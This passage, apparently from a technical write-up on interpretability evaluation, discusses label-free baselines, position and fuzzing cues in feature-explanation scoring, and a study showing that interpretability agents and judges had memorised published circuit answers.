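Another test is to leave the label out, but the result depends on how one removes it. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts and labels to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.53 on new features. The same kind of model trained without labels scored 0.44, or 83 per cent as much. Given a blank label, the first model kept only 12 per cent of its score, mainly because it had been trained only with real labels. A blank label therefore exaggerates how much the label contributes.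 A fair baseline is the best predictor that anyone can build without the label, whether by training a model or by searching for simple rules.

Comparing a label with another feature's label is an easy test, much like comparing it with the random class names in CoSy's checks. The test can show that the scorer uses the label, but not that "can't" is a better label than "n't". Showing that requires a wrong label close to the one under test, such as a slightly broader version of it.

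### Removing the cues

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The best rule based on position alone then scored 0.015. Joining several of Neuronpedia's excerpts into one passage didn't help, because the activations stayed in the middle of each piece.

For fuzzing, the remedy is to give each inactive excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of marks in activating excerpts and $P_-$ the distribution in inactive ones. No rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

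$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the ninth token has a mark in 98 per cent of activating excerpts and 2 per cent of inactive ones, for example, a rule can reach 0.98. Once the distributions match, the limit is 0.5. Chen derived this repair but didn't build such a test.

For simulation on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, he separates the skill of telling which excerpts are active from the skill of telling which tokens within an excerpt are active. Of Jev's 0.331 on ordinary text, 0.285 came from the second skill, and that part can't come from knowing the order of the excerpts. He also recommends publishing the score of the best label-free rule beside every result, which requires no new data.

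Jev scored the same labels for the same 49 features at an average of 0.48 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.33 on ordinary text. The excerpts also differed in length and in their share of inactive text, so the position cue may explain only part of the drop. The features ranked fairly similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.73. Chen therefore found no proof that the cue distorts rankings, but the average score would pass a fixed threshold of 0.4 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and fail it on ordinary text.

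### Agents that may already know the answer

Testing agents on whether they reproduce published human findings raises another problem. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues studied agents that explain circuits, groups of network components that together perform a task, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In one task, a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

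The Claude Opus 4.1 agent formed hypotheses about each component and tested them with experiments it designed. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to those in six published analyses. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and one attempt. An evaluation based only on the final description does not take into account whether the agent tested it.

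The published answers were sometimes incomplete. One paper described a head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that reported this could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Claude had also memorised some of the answers. When asked about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task, it listed the heads by number and gave their functions without running an experiment. Its memorisation was easy to miss because its analysis never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the original paper's terms and still contained mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised the answers too. Given only a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude also guessed a mechanism close to the published one.

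Haklay and colleagues mixed Claude's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled part exceeded 70 per cent, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain Claude's success. The steady accuracy before that point is harder to interpret, since Claude may have been filling gaps from memory or may have recognised the pattern despite the noise.

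They also propose a score that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. Groups of heads from the published analyses scored better than random groups, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The score tests only whether the right heads are grouped together, so a correct group with a wrong description would still pass.

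### How far this applies to neuron labels

Incomplete human labels are also a problem for neurons, because people often base them on a few top-activating examples. When an automatic label disagrees with a human one, the automatic label may be better. But anyone can check a neuron label without a human answer by testing it against measured activations.

Memorisation is probably less serious for neurons than for the circuit in the "Mary and John" task. That circuit is famous and has a few dozen components at most, whereas OpenAI published labels for 307,200 neurons, few of which anyone has discussed. Memorisation is still possible, and Chen couldn't rule out that Jev had trained on OpenAI's data. Features from a newly trained autoencoder avoid the problem because they have no labels yet. Synthetic neurons like those built to test MAIA also avoid it if they are new.

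Guessing a label without the activations is also harder for a neuron than for a circuit component, because the prompts in a circuit task reveal what the components are for, while a neuron could respond to almost anything. But an explainer given ten legal documents can write "legal language" without using the activations. This can be tested by shuffling the activations among the tokens and texts before giving them to the explainer. If the label stays the same, it came from the general topic of the texts and not from the neuron's behaviour.
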